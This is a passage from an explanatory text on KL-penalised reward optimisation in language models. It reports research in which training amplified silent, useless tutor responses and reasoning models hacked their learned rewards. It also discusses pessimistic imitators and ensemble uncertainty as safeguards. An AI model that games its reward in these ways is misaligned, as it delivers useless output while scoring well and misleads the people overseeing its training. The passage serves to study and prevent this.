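| Base model v. 20 nats | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| Base model v. 10 nats | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| 10 nats v. 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. In longer conversations, the same budget allowed less divergence per word, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same or rose. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

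The experiment supports one part of the argument, that training can easily amplify a simple behavior that the demonstrators would rarely or never show. It doesn't show an agent waiting for a new event or pursuing a dangerous plan. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, so the experiment doesn't establish whether near-optimal policies are generally simple, as the theorem requires.

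Xu and colleagues found the KL penalty too strict, since it excluded good summaries at 114 nats. It allowed a useless teacher at only 10 nats in the work of Cohen and colleagues, who found it too lenient. Both can be right, because the penalty measures how unusual a behavior is, regardless of its quality.

### Replacing the base model

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but measuring divergence from the pessimistic imitator, which acts only where its models of the demonstrator agree. The imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, provided the true model is among those it keeps. Lowering the base model's probabilities can only increase a policy's divergence from it, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator and still can't do anything the demonstrator would never do.

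Like the imitator, the agent must sometimes ask for help instead of acting. Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a first step, but they hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is good reason to think it covers all the relevant possibilities. That condition can easily fail, as the shared errors in reward ensembles show.

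### Good answers that look unfamiliar

Caution about learned rewards also lowers the scores of good answers that don't resemble the data. An original solution can then stay underrated because the system never returns it for anyone to judge, like the bandit arm that the lower-bound rule never tries. The pessimistic imitator goes further and rules out any action the demonstrators would never take. Cohen and colleagues accept that this could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

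But pessimism doesn't necessarily make answers more uniform. The lists, long summaries and silent teachers all came from too little caution, and InferenceTimePessimism with a large $\beta$ spreads its choices over many answers instead of always returning the top-scoring one.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively offline hacked their rewards more during later online training, so caution in one stage may even do harm in the next. The experiment used an ensemble of three reward models to compute both the reward and the uncertainty, so errors shared by all three would not show up as uncertainty.

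The natural remedy for unfamiliar answers is to ask people about them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving that used disagreement within an ensemble to choose comparisons for training. The ensemble learned no better from the comparisons it was least certain about than from random ones. Its uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, partly because all its members came from the same language model.
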